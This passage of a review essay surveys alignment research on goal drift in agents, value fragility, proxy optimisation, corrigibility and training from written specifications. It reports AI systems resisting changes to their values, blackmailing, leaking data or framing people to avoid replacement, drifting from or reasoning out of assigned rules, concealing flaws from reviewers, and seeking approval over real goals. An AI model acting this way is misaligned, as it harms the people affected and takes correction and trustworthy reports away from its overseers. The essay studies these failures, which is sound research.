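They then fine-tuned a Llama and a Gemma model on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, followed by up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe answers started out safer, but their safety fell faster and they ended up less safe than the others. The same happened with positive and negative film reviews. The early drop was steeper in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining.

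Because the later examples taught the opposite of the earlier ones, it's hard to tell a return to pretraining behaviour from ordinary learning of the new material. But ordinary learning doesn't easily explain why more safe examples led to a worse result. A more relevant test for deployed systems would use harmless data on an unrelated subject, and Ji and colleagues cite earlier findings that such data can weaken safety too. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on their theory, links reversion especially to examples whose answers differ sharply from those the aligned model would have given. If that is right, developers could reduce reversion by choosing which examples to train on.

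Retraining misaligned GPT-4o on secure code showed that small datasets can also improve a model. If elasticity is real, a value widely supported in pretraining text should outlast one that appears only in the fine-tuning data, regardless of how briefly either can be stated.

### Assigned goals over long tasks

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it works on a task, so drift within the task has to come from its context or its reasoning. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this with agents that managed a simulated share portfolio. The system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the context, gave each agent a goal, such as keeping carbon emissions low. News stories and emails then pressed it towards a competing goal, such as profit, without ever ordering it to switch. The drift score is

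$$GD = \max(0,\; \phi_{\text{baseline}} - \phi_{\text{test}})$$

where $\phi$ is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its assigned goal. An agent that invests 80% this way when left alone and 60% under pressure scores 0.2.

When the prompt only stated that the goal was profit, four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. A prompt that told them to completely ignore emissions reduced these scores considerably. The models had more trouble when instructed to pursue profit for a while and then return to low emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no purchases that showed drift in 240 runs, some with more than 90,000 tokens of context, though it sometimes failed to sell shares it had bought earlier.

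When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking period with one token repeated to the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so the agents didn't seem to be forgetting a distant instruction. When they replaced the agent's own earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their past behaviour, although most of the correlations behind that conclusion were not statistically significant.

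*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can lose its objective. In *commitment drift*, the goal drops out of later contexts. In *binding drift*, the goal is still there, but the model no longer connects it to the things it refers to. The valley system would show commitment drift if a summary of its instructions left out the mussels, and binding drift if it still had the instruction but applied it to the wrong species. Repeating the goal would fix only the commitment drift.

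Newer models resist direct pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the same kind of simulation and found almost no drift over 30 rounds. But when these models took over a portfolio from GPT-4o mini, with the record of its drift in their context, many of them continued that drift. Across the tests, only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient. Several models identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, yet kept the unsuitable shares they had inherited. A preliminary version set in an emergency room suggested that the effect of an inherited record depends heavily on the task.

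Menon and colleagues also found that models can fail by keeping an old goal after their instructions change. After 15 rounds, they changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched, so reasoning may help a system detect that its instructions have changed.

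Drift may be rarer in conversation. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave models personas with particular values and had them talk to one another. By a strict measure, 1.9% of GPT-4o's personas and 6.4% of Gemma-4-E4B's moved away from the values they expressed in their first two conversations.

In all these experiments the goals came from a prompt. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an instruction conflicts with values from training. Coding agents had to complete 12 tasks under a rule, such as reusing an earlier login check to save time, while comments in the code argued that this was insecure. GPT-5 mini broke the rule more and more often, and every time by the ninth task. When the rule required security and the comments argued for speed, it showed little such drift. Grok Code Fast 1, however,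 dropped a privacy rule when comments argued that anonymous data were less useful.

GPT-5 mini drifted from its instructions because a value from training persisted. Whether that is desirable depends on whether the comments are true, and Saebo and colleagues point out that an attacker could invent a security problem to make an agent disobey. An automated judge found that the agent planned its violations openly, at a rate that also reached 100% by the ninth task. This comes close to a system reasoning its way out of a constraint, but to show that the reasoning contributed to the violations, the researchers would have had to change or remove it while leaving the comments in place.

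Values can resist both instructions and retraining. Arike and colleagues cite 2024 work by Greenblatt and colleagues in which language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being prompted to. If the values are wrong, this is a problem because the system may resist the feedback that should correct it, or behave well during retraining without its values changing.

### Byrnes's dilemma

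Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI systems modelled on the brain, describes a dilemma between freezing a system's values and continuing to update them. He imagines a system with two learning processes. One updates its beliefs about the world and has to keep running for the system to learn anything new. The other adjusts its desires to match a reward signal, and developers could in principle switch it off.

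If developers leave the training signal on, the system's desires come to fit the signal more and more closely, including its mistakes. When the signal depends on human approval, the system may learn to want approval by any means, and Byrnes gives the example of kidnapping people's families to force good ratings. If developers switch the signal off, the system keeps desires built on the concepts it had at the time, such as "human flourishing". Such a concept combines associations that usually occur together but may conflict in new situations. People can then think further and consult their own reactions. Byrnes doubts that a system without human social instincts could do the same. It might resolve the conflict almost at random, or stop caring about it.

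The valley system could run into either problem. Suppose the engineers stop updating the conservation version after a few good years, and then the climate warms. The trout move upstream to colder water, and the ecologists would now accept them anywhere in the basin, but the system keeps pumping cold groundwater into the valley to maintain the old numbers there. If the engineers instead keep updating it from the ecologists' yearly counts, it may learn that gathering fish near the survey sites raises its score more easily than keeping the whole river healthy. Similarly, the reflective version may learn to supply extra water in the weeks before the residents' survey.

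A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Let the right value move by $\delta$ a year, and let the signal differ from it by a constant $b$. A system that stopped updating $t$ years ago is wrong by $\delta t$, and one that follows the signal perfectly is wrong by $b$. Stopping is therefore the better choice until

$$t = \frac{b}{\delta}$$

With $\delta = 0.02$ and $b = 0.1$, that is five years. Giving the system control of the whole basin would probably increase both $\delta$ and $b$, because it would meet more situations that its old values don't fit and have more ways to influence the counts. More power can therefore make both choices worse without favouring either.

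Developers can also update a system selectively. Byrnes thinks that stopping all updates at a fixed time is too crude, and he suggests that human compassion may follow a more selective rule, in which people learn to recognise others' feelings when those others are present and pause this learning when they are absent. That would help explain why most people don't gradually learn to cheat friends who aren't there. The valley's engineers could similarly update the system only from sites that the ecologists pick at random after the season. The system would then gain nothing by favouring particular sites, but it could still raise the count by releasing hatchery fish everywhere.

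A target that refers to people's wishes may also need fewer updates. The reflective version could keep aiming for whatever the residents would want on reflection, and update only its beliefs when they change their minds about the trout. This works as long as its idea of "on reflection" still fits the new situation, which Byrnes doubts.

Some of Byrnes's readers reply that language models already judge unfamiliar moral cases well, so values that stop updating may not be so brittle. He answers that the cases are less unfamiliar than they look, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. He thinks today's language models are basically fine, mainly because they imitate human text, but he expects reinforcement learning to shape future systems more. Google DeepMind's results for Gemini fit his account of current models but don't test his forecast.

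The dilemma applies less neatly to language models, whose beliefs and desires, if they have any, share the same weights. Developers also usually retrain these models in rounds, so they face the choice in each round rather than once. But a capable system might make the choice itself by avoiding experiences that would change its desires. Byrnes compares such a system to a person who never tries cigarettes for fear of becoming addicted. Avoiding such experiences protects bad values as well as good ones, and which the system protects may depend on the order of its training or even on chance.

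Another solution would be a desire so precise that no new situation could make it ambiguous. Byrnes doesn't rule this out, but he knows of no concept that would stay precise in every future a powerful system could bring about, be safe for that system to pursue single-mindedly, and also help society withstand other AI systems that are out of control.

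## Whether simpler targets generalise better: the arguments

People who propose simple targets usually hope that a system will learn a short target more accurately from the same amount of feedback, and that a target with fewer parts can go wrong in fewer ways. This is less than the perfectly precise desire that Byrnes was looking for. Assessing these hopes requires first defining "simple", because a target can be simple in one way and complicated in another.

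### Three meanings of "simple"

One measure of a target's complexity is the length, in bits, of its shortest description in a fixed language, such as a programming language chosen before training. "Keep the water at the bridge between 2.1 and 2.4 metres" has a short description, provided the program can read the gauge. "Keep every native species in the valley" has a long one, because the program would also need to tell a trout from a grayling in any conditions where either might appear.

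A target can also have a short description in terms of concepts a trained model already has. A language model has learned what a species is, so a few extra bits are enough to specify the conservation target. But "treat the residents decently" may take just as few, although no programmer could write it out in code. Conservation therefore has a smaller advantage over human values in a language model than in a network that starts with no concepts.

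Finally, a target can be easy for people to judge. Most residents can tell whether the system treated a neighbour decently last week. The target "Keep every native species alive for the next 500 years" is ten words long, but the ecologists couldn't reliably say which of two monthly forecasts serves it better.

The length of a target's shortest description also depends on the language used. Between any two general-purpose programming languages, that length differs by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. But this constant can be larger than the whole description of every target being compared, so conservation may be simpler than decency in one language and more complex in another.

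### How many labels a short target needs

Blumer and colleagues gave the standard mathematical argument for short targets in 1987, in a paper named after Occam's razor. Suppose people label $m$ situations as acceptable or unacceptable, and a learner then picks any rule of at most $K$ bits that agrees with all the labels. The language contains at most about $2^K$ such rules. If a rule is wrong in more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of situations, the chance that it agrees with $m$ independent, correct labels is less than $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. The chance that any bad rule passes is therefore at most $2^K e^{-\varepsilon m}$. To keep this below $\delta$, it is enough to collect

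$$m \;\geq\; \frac{K \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

labels. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a 100-bit target needs about 7,200 labels and a 10,000-bit target about 693,000. If the longer target takes only 20 bits to state in terms of a pretrained model's concepts, and the learner searches in those terms, about 1,700 labels are enough. Good concepts can therefore save more labels than a shorter target would.

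This guarantee holds for the training distribution and weakens after a shift. The situations that the rule gets wrong had a total probability of at most $\varepsilon$ in training, so if no situation has become more than $B$ times likelier, the error is at most $B\varepsilon$. With $B = 10$, an error of 1% can grow to 10%. Bringing it back to 1% takes ten times as many labels, about 72,000 for the short target and 6.9 million for the long one, so the short target keeps its advantage. With $B = 100$, the original bound of 1% grows to 100% and no longer limits the error. The guarantee also disappears if the shift creates situations that were impossible in training, as a power shift usually does, because then no finite $B$ exists.

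Simplicity might still help there in another way. Zhao's proof used two rules that agree on everything in training but disagree on some situations outside it. One of those rules will often be longer because it has to specify the exception. A learner biased towards short rules would then apply the intended rule to the new situations. But this works only if no shorter rule fits the training data, and simplifying the intended target doesn't guarantee that. In the valley, "keep the water at the bridge near its usual level" is shorter than the conservation target and fits almost all the same forecasts.

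### Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile

A system could learn "keep every native species at its present numbers" perfectly and then empty the valley of people to achieve it. The classic argument for expecting such omissions to be disastrous comes from Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. It has three premises, the last of which the essay mostly takes for granted:

1. Human value has several parts, and the loss of any one of certain parts would leave the future worth almost nothing.
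2. A mind that lacks one of these parts won't acquire it merely by becoming more intelligent or by surviving competition.
3. Whatever controls the future will push it hard towards its own goals.

It follows that a future controlled by a mind without one of these parts would be worth almost nothing by human standards.

Yudkowsky supports the first premise with thought experiments. A mind with nearly all human values except boredom might replay one excellent experience forever. A mind that wanted the feelings of discovery, love and friendship, but didn't care whether they matched anything real, would produce only those feelings. A third might make real discoveries but not value conscious experience, so nobody would be there to enjoy them. He isn't sure that this last mind is possible, and he doesn't claim that every such loss would be fatal.

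He defends the second premise by arguing that the human desire for novelty is an accident of evolution. An ideal maximiser would explore only while exploring helped it achieve its goals, then repeat the best option it had found. It wouldn't see this as a mistake, because it would judge any proposed change to its goals by the goals it already had.

Carlsmith cites an objection from the researcher Katja Grace that these examples are rather special ways for values to be slightly different, because each one deletes a whole component. A system that has all the components but gets some of them a little wrong might do much better. Carlsmith also offers the closest thing he has seen to a general argument. Within a limited set of options, a slightly wrong measure of value may correlate with the right one. But an extreme search covers a far larger set, where the two may no longer be related. If they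 aren't, the option that scores highest on the wrong measure would be no better on average than one picked at random.

In the best-of-n sampling examples, when the score had rare, very large errors, the highest-scoring of 10,000 options was about as good as a random one. When the errors were normally distributed, more selection kept improving the result. The general argument therefore needs a claim about how errors are distributed, as well as the claim that they exist.

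Carlsmith also worries that the argument applies too widely. Some of his friends see nothing wrong with repeating the best experience for ever. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who care above all about preventing suffering, agree about most everyday choices but would want utterly different things from a whole universe. If every small difference in values were disastrous, most people's ideal futures would be nearly worthless to one another. Carlsmith thinks many people, given power over a whole universe, would do far better than that. If he is right, some differences between value systems are tolerable, but probably not the loss of most of what people care about, which a simple target would involve.

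### What happens to the things a target leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a theorem about objectives that omit some of what people value. They describe the world by $L$ attributes that people value, such as clean water or good schools. True utility $U$ rises with every attribute. Limited resources require $C(s) \leq 0$ for any feasible state $s$, where the cost $C$ also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. A robot receives a proxy for utility that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest, and it increases that proxy as far as the limits allow.

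If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. As long as one is above its floor, the robot can still get a higher score by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a small example that can be adapted to the valley. Let $x$ stand for the state of the fish and $y$ for the state of the farms, with

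$$U = x + y, \qquad 2^x + 2^y \leq 20, \qquad x, y \geq 0$$

The best feasible state has $x = y \approx 3.32$, for a total of 6.64. Suppose the valley starts at $x = y = 2$, a total of 4, with resources to spare. A system that maximises only fish can raise $x$ to 4 before it runs out of spare resources, and the total rises to 6. After that, it can raise $x$ further only by taking resources from the farms. It finishes at $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$, and the total falls to 4.25.

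A lower floor makes the outcome worse. If the state of the farms can fall to −5, the total ends at about −0.7, and if it can fall to −100, the total ends at about −96. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem generalises this. For any level of utility, however low, optimising the proxy eventually pushes true utility to that level or below, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds exactly when the set of states that satisfy both $C(s) \leq 0$ and $U(s) \geq u$ is compact for every $u$. Loosely, compactness means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. In their example, a recommendation system can affect advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of a community. Optimising any two of these four eventually brings total utility below its starting level.

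Neth has two objections. First, the theorem doesn't establish that the floors are low enough, and in the valley example the total ended slightly above its starting value of 4. Second, compactness rules out any utility function with a lower limit, though a proxy can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He suggests a condition he calls *Actual Balance*. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Optimising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. If the valley starts at $x = y = 3$, a total of 6, the condition holds, and the system brings the total down to 4.25.

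Actual Balance seems likely to hold for most simple targets, since few residents would give up every farm and home for healthier fish. But it concerns only where the process ends, and Neth stresses that it doesn't show how soon the damage begins.

The theorem also assumes that the robot always pursues more of what its proxy measures. A target such as keeping fish at their present numbers has a ceiling, and once the system reaches it, taking more from the farms gains nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in a passage quoted in Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, that a system can nearly always use a little more matter and energy to achieve its goal a little more reliably. The ceiling therefore helps only if the valley system also stops once the fish are likely enough to survive. If it maximises the probability of their survival instead, it might still drain the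 farms to raise that probability from 99.98% to 99.99%.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. In the first, the robot leaves every omitted attribute exactly as it was, so any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. But somebody has to tell the robot what to leave alone, or it has to avoid changing anything beyond its task, which is hard for a system that controls a river. The second is to update the proxy regularly. People choose the attributes that currently yield the most value for the resources they use, the robot improves those for a short time, and then people choose again. This works if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and doesn't interfere with their ability to change its goal. Neth replies that choosing the attributes correctly requires knowledge of true utility, and people needed a proxy because they lacked that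 knowledge. He prefers the more modest rule of stopping whenever things are visibly getting worse and looking for a better proxy.

### Whether a fuller target is safer

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), a paper from the research group Dovetail, shows that including everything people value in the target isn't enough to rule out disaster. It calls a system's values catastrophic if every way of optimising them hard enough drives expected human value to the bottom of the scale. The paper's example is a railway junction with two switches and therefore four possible states. The system values three of the states exactly as people do, so it would pass a test that tolerated one disagreement in four, but it gives the highest value to the fourth state, in which two trains collide.

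For a continuous range of states, the paper proves that any tolerance above zero lets some catastrophic values through, because they can match human values almost everywhere and still have a narrow spike at the worst state. A limit on the largest disagreement at any state would exclude the worst cases, but nobody can check every state to confirm that the limit holds. If two value functions never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, a system that maximises one loses at most $2\varepsilon$ on the other.

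The most important result for fuller targets covers systems that value every attribute people value but trade them off at different rates. The worst of these systems ends at the worst state on the frontier, where one attribute can rise only if another falls. In the valley example, a system that gives fish four times the weight of farms ends at $x = 4$ and $y = 2$, for a total of 6, not far below the best possible 6.64. If it gives fish at least 19 times the weight, the farms end at zero, as if the target had left them out. In this example, a moderate error in the weights lowers the total much less than omitting an attribute does. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic?*, a post that explains the paper, acknowledges that the paper's theorems show only that catastrophic values can pass a test, not how likely this is. If we estimate that likelihood by treating simpler value functions as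 more probable, we can make the answer arbitrarily high or low by choosing the language used to measure simplicity.

A small error in a reward can cause a large failure. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that should reach a valuable goal by passing through a useful intermediate state. Reaching the goal earns a reward of $M$ and is followed by a long period with no reward. The proxy is correct except that it also gives $M/20$ for each step in the intermediate state. If a round trip to the goal takes 100 steps, pursuing the goal earns an average of $M/100$ per step. Waiting in the intermediate state earns five times as much, so the agent waits there for ever. A fuller target gives developers more places to make this kind of mistake, but they can also make it with a simple one. For example, the valley's conservation system might treat clean water readings as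 valuable in themselves and keep the river nearly lifeless so that nothing spoils them.

### Knowing what people value and caring about it

Some researchers doubt that the complexity of human values is still much of an obstacle. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people, so developers were much closer to having a usable specification of human values than earlier writers had expected. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of alignment, had argued in 2020 that a network might form a concept of human values simply because it helps to predict what people do. A small amount of further training could then point the system at that concept. If either argument is right, $K$ in the Occam bound is small for human values, even though specifying them in code would take an enormous program.

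The usual reply is that a system can know what people value without caring about it, as a con artist understands honesty. Carlsmith accepts the distinction but thinks that knowing makes caring more likely. Natural selection could never have aimed human motives directly at genetic fitness, because until recently nobody had the concept. A language model already has concepts of honesty and harm when feedback training begins, so the training can build motives out of them.

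Feedback might still attach the motive to the wrong concept. "What the raters will approve of" is also a short description for a language model, and it fits the raters' mistakes as well as their good judgements. Suppose raters mislabel 1% of 10,000 cases in a way that the model can predict. Explaining the labels by "what the residents want" would take about 800 extra bits to record the exceptions, while "what the raters will approve of" would take none. If training favours the shortest complete explanation, the learner will end up with approval unless that concept takes over 800 bits more to state. With mistakes in only 0.1% of cases, the exceptions take about 110 bits. Real training doesn't follow this calculation exactly, but it suggests that how accurately people can judge a target may matter more than how briefly they can state it.

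### How hard the system optimises

In the valley example, the system that ignored the farms did a lot of good before it did any harm. If it had stopped once the spare resources ran out, the total would have risen from 4 to 6. Fragility therefore depends on how hard a system optimises as well as how wrong its target is. A moderately powerful system with a poor target might be safer than a very powerful one with a better target.

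Carlsmith thinks developers can avoid building a *sovereign* AI, Yudkowsky's term for a system that people would trust to shape the whole future without correction. Even with perfect values, such a system would take control away from people. Most customers want results within a few years and have no use for a system that optimises distant galaxies. A system with a flawed long-term goal might not try to seize power, because it might be fairly satisfied with what it can already get legitimately, object to the methods required, or fear the consequences of failure. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mostly assume that the system could take over so easily that none of this would matter.

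That assumption becomes more plausible as systems gain power. Developers would also have to know when to stop a system, and they may be unable to measure total utility, even though they can measure the proxy. Both problems make it valuable for a system to let people correct it.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

A *corrigible* system lets the people responsible for it switch it off or change its goals, and doesn't deceive them about what needs changing. Carlsmith notes that some writers use the word more loosely, for any powerful AI that is safe despite imperfect values. The two meanings differ when applied to people, who resist being killed or brainwashed but mostly don't want to destroy humanity.

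Corrigibility is probably the best-developed proposal for a simple target. In *Corrigibility as Singular Target* (2024), Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes a version in which a system wants only to help its *principal*, the person or group it answers to, stay in control of it and fix its flaws. It would still do useful work, but only because its principal asked for it. Harms wants corrigibility to be the only goal because any other goal gives the system a reason to resist some corrections. A system that also cared about fish, for example, would have a reason to resist if its principal told it to stop protecting them. The 2024 experiments in which language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values suggest that such conflicts can occur in practice.

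Harms also argues, as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had earlier, that near misses at corrigibility tend to correct themselves. An almost corrigible system wants its principal to find its remaining flaws, including flaws in its corrigibility, so it helps to remove them. A system with a slightly wrong conservation target, such as one that cares about almost the right fish, has no such reason to help anyone correct it. If Harms is right, corrigibility can be learned less exactly than other targets.

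The claim depends on whether the system has flaws that people cannot see. Suppose it starts with 16 flaws, and each review removes half of the flaws people can see. If people can see them all, half a flaw is left on average after five reviews. If the system conceals four of them, those four remain after any number of reviews. A system might, for example, have learned that its principal is in control whenever the principal feels in control. It would then reassure people instead of informing them, and reviewers who relied on its reports would not discover the problem.

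Corrigibility can be described briefly in English, and perhaps also in a language model's concepts, but people find it hard to judge whether a system is corrigible. A rater can see whether a system stopped when told to, but will find it much harder to see whether the system had talked someone out of wanting to stop it, especially if the rater is that person. Feedback on corrigibility is therefore likely to contain the kind of predictable mistakes that teach a system to seek approval.

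Yudkowsky's objection is more theoretical. He argues that powerful systems will come to maximise a consistent utility function, because any system that doesn't can be led through a series of choices that leaves it worse off by its own standards. In his view, a system that maximises almost anything has a reason to avoid being switched off. Carlsmith replies that the theorems behind this argument don't involve time, so they don't rule out a system that applies a new standard at each moment. He adds that even if inconsistency does leave a system worse off, the loss may be too small to matter. He thinks of corrigibility as a rule about present actions, like a refusal to lie, so a corrigible system would obey an order to shut down even though it couldn't follow instructions afterwards.

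Harms's version could be riskier if the system treated its principal's control as an outcome to maximise, because it might then try to protect that control against accidents, rivals and elections. A system that only followed a rule about its own actions would have no reason to do this, but it would also do less to help people find its flaws.

A corrigible system is also only as good as the people who correct it. If the regional government ordered the removal of a village, a perfectly corrigible basin system might explain the consequences and then carry out the order. The values that a simple target leaves out would have to come from the principal, who may not share them or may not notice in time that the system is damaging something valuable. If the principal notices too late, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee for regular updates fails even if the system willingly accepts correction,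 because the guarantee requires the system to change the world slowly enough for people to react.

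## Short principles, detailed specifications and explained reasons: the experiments

Researchers can also test simple targets by comparing models trained on them with models trained on longer alternatives. Most such experiments use a *specification*, a written statement of the values and behavior that developers want from a model. A specification can be short or long, and it can explain its rules or only state them. The situations in the training data can also be varied or similar. These three variables are easy to confuse because adding reasons makes a specification longer, and a longer specification usually covers more situations.

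### One principle against a list

In an early test at Anthropic, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained models on roughly one idea, doing what is best for humanity. They used constitutional AI, in which a language model replaces the human raters. The model reads two answers and a written principle, then picks the answer that fits the principle better. The researchers then fit a reward model to these choices.

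One reward model learned from a list of specific principles against five traits: taking risks, insisting on a self-identity, and stating a desire for power, self-preservation or self-replication. Another learned only from the general principle, worded nine ways. Both learned from the same questions and pairs of answers, so any difference between them came from the principles.

At 175 billion parameters, the general version was only slightly worse on average at recognising the unwanted traits. It did poorly on self-identity, preferring the right answer nearly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less obviously connected to the good of humanity. If so, a list helps most with conduct that developers want but a model wouldn't derive from the general principle.

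The general principle seemed to work only in the largest reward model. This is weak evidence that a short principle needs a model with rich concepts, because the model that interpreted the principle had 175 billion parameters throughout. Only the reward model trained on that model's choices varied in size, and the specific principles also worked much better at the largest size.

Kundu and colleagues then trained policies by reinforcement learning. When human data on helpfulness was added, crowdworkers judged the policy trained on the general principle nearly as harmless as one trained on Anthropic's usual, longer list. The general-principle policy also stated less desire for power or survival, but the principle's brevity may not be the reason, because only this policy's reward model was trained on questions about such traits. Without the helpfulness data, the policy became evasive after about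 250 training steps.

All these tests measured what models wrote, so the results may not carry over to actions. Some models, for example, refused to transfer too much money but stopped refusing once they had a tool to do it.

### Reading the specification before fine-tuning

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) address the problem that examples of good behavior are usually consistent with more than one value. They add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss the specification and the reasons behind it. They then fine-tune the model on examples of the behavior they want.

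In the simplest demonstration, two copies of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters were trained on different documents and then fine-tuned on the same examples of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One set of documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the model trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the other endorsed more pro-American positions on economics and culture.

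Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated this experiment with six models and found a weaker effect. Documents about liking American things might make a model more pro-American by themselves, with no help from the cheese. To check, they calculated

$$I = (T_{11} - T_{01}) - (T_{10} - T_{00})$$

where $T$ is the model's score on the value. The first subscript is 1 if the model read the documents, and the second is 1 if it had the cheese examples. $I$ is positive if the documents have more effect when the cheese examples follow. It was clearly positive in six of 12 tests, marginally positive in one, and indistinguishable from zero in the other five. For Llama it was 0.16 for the American value and −0.04 for affordability. Baines and colleagues lacked some of the original data and scoring code and ran each condition once, while Li and colleagues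 had four training runs per condition. The demonstration shows that documents can determine which value a model learns, but not that they reliably do.

Li and colleagues also tested *agentic misalignment*, in which an agent takes harmful actions to preserve itself or its goals. The model handles a company's email, learns from the messages that it may be replaced, and can try to prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The specification drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence and explained, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment. The fine-tuning examples were single chat exchanges. The table shows how often the models chose a harmful action.

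| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

This result holds up better than the one about cheese. When Baines and colleagues tested the released models, they measured rates of 3% for Qwen2.5 and 11% for Qwen3 with the combination of documents and examples with reasoning. They found that the documents made a large difference to Qwen2.5 but lowered Qwen3's rate only from 14% to 11%.

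The documents also reduced the number of examples needed. Models trained on them did as well as models that had 10 to 60 times as many examples but no documents. But with enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 did as well without the documents as with them. Both versions then scored close to zero, so the test could no longer show a difference between them.

### Bare rules, explained rules and more rules

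Li and colleagues then used the method to compare three specifications built on the same five rules. The first only stated the rules. The second added the values and reasons behind each rule. The third divided the rules into many subrules until it was as long as the second. All three used the same amount of training data.

Adding either subrules or reasons to the bare rules reduced agentic misalignment. Reasons had a clearer advantage over subrules in preventing what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

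The three specifications describe the same conduct in different amounts of detail, so the fact that the shortest generalised worst does not necessarily count against simple targets. A simple target asks for fewer things, but developers could still explain it at length. The valley's engineers could write a hundred pages on why native species matter and what counts as losing one, without adding anything about farms. If the result applies to conservation at all, it suggests that they should explain the target in that kind of detail.

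### Training near the test and far from it

Anthropic applied similar ideas to its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) measured misbehaviour with three *honeypots*, test scenarios designed to elicit it. The model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases on average. The researchers mainly blame gaps in its safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chat.

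They first trained the model on about 10,000 scenarios much like the tests, keeping only answers in which it resisted the temptation. This lowered the rate to 15%. They then generated new answers with an extra instruction, such as telling the model to think carefully about its role and act openly, and removed the instruction before training. The model resisted in these answers too, but it discussed its ethical reasons more often. Training on the answers from the best instruction lowered the rate to about 3%. The instruction may also have improved the answers in other ways, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the reasons.

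Training far from the test worked better still. In the "difficult advice" data, it is the user who faces the dilemma, and the model only advises. In one example, a security engineer at a power grid asks how much automated defences should be allowed to do without human approval. About 3 million tokens of these conversations lowered the honeypot rate to about 1%, which took about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. (The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* puts the result at zero, but the detailed comparisons imply about 1%.)

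The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the honeypots, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which never had that training. Training a model on scenarios close to the test can therefore improve its test results much more than its values.

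Using training data unlike the test wasn't enough by itself. Claude rewrote each answer in the advice data to fit Anthropic's *constitution*, the company's name for its specification. Without this step, the rate was 19%, worse than the 15% from training on plain refusals in scenarios like the test.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI systems behave well. Together these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Turning the documents into questions and answers made them less effective at teaching the constitution's contents. The researchers don't know which features of the stories matter.

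In these experiments, a developer tested its own models, and outsiders can't repeat the training. Kutasov and colleagues say the tests cover only some kinds of misbehaviour, and they don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

### What each comparison isolates

Only some of these experiments change one thing at a time.

| Comparison | Variable of interest | What else differed |
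|---|---|---|
| Kundu and colleagues: one general principle or a list | Length and generality | Questions and answers were identical |
| Li and colleagues: bare or explained rules | Reasons | Length |
| Li and colleagues: explained rules or subrules | Reasons | Amount of detail about conduct |
| Kutasov and colleagues: refusals with more or less ethical reasoning | Reasons | Perhaps other qualities of the answers |
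| Kutasov and colleagues: test-like scenarios or advice | Distance from the test | Who faces the dilemma, and how Claude revised the answers |
| Kutasov and colleagues: plain chat or chat with extra tools and instructions | Variety | Users' requests were identical |

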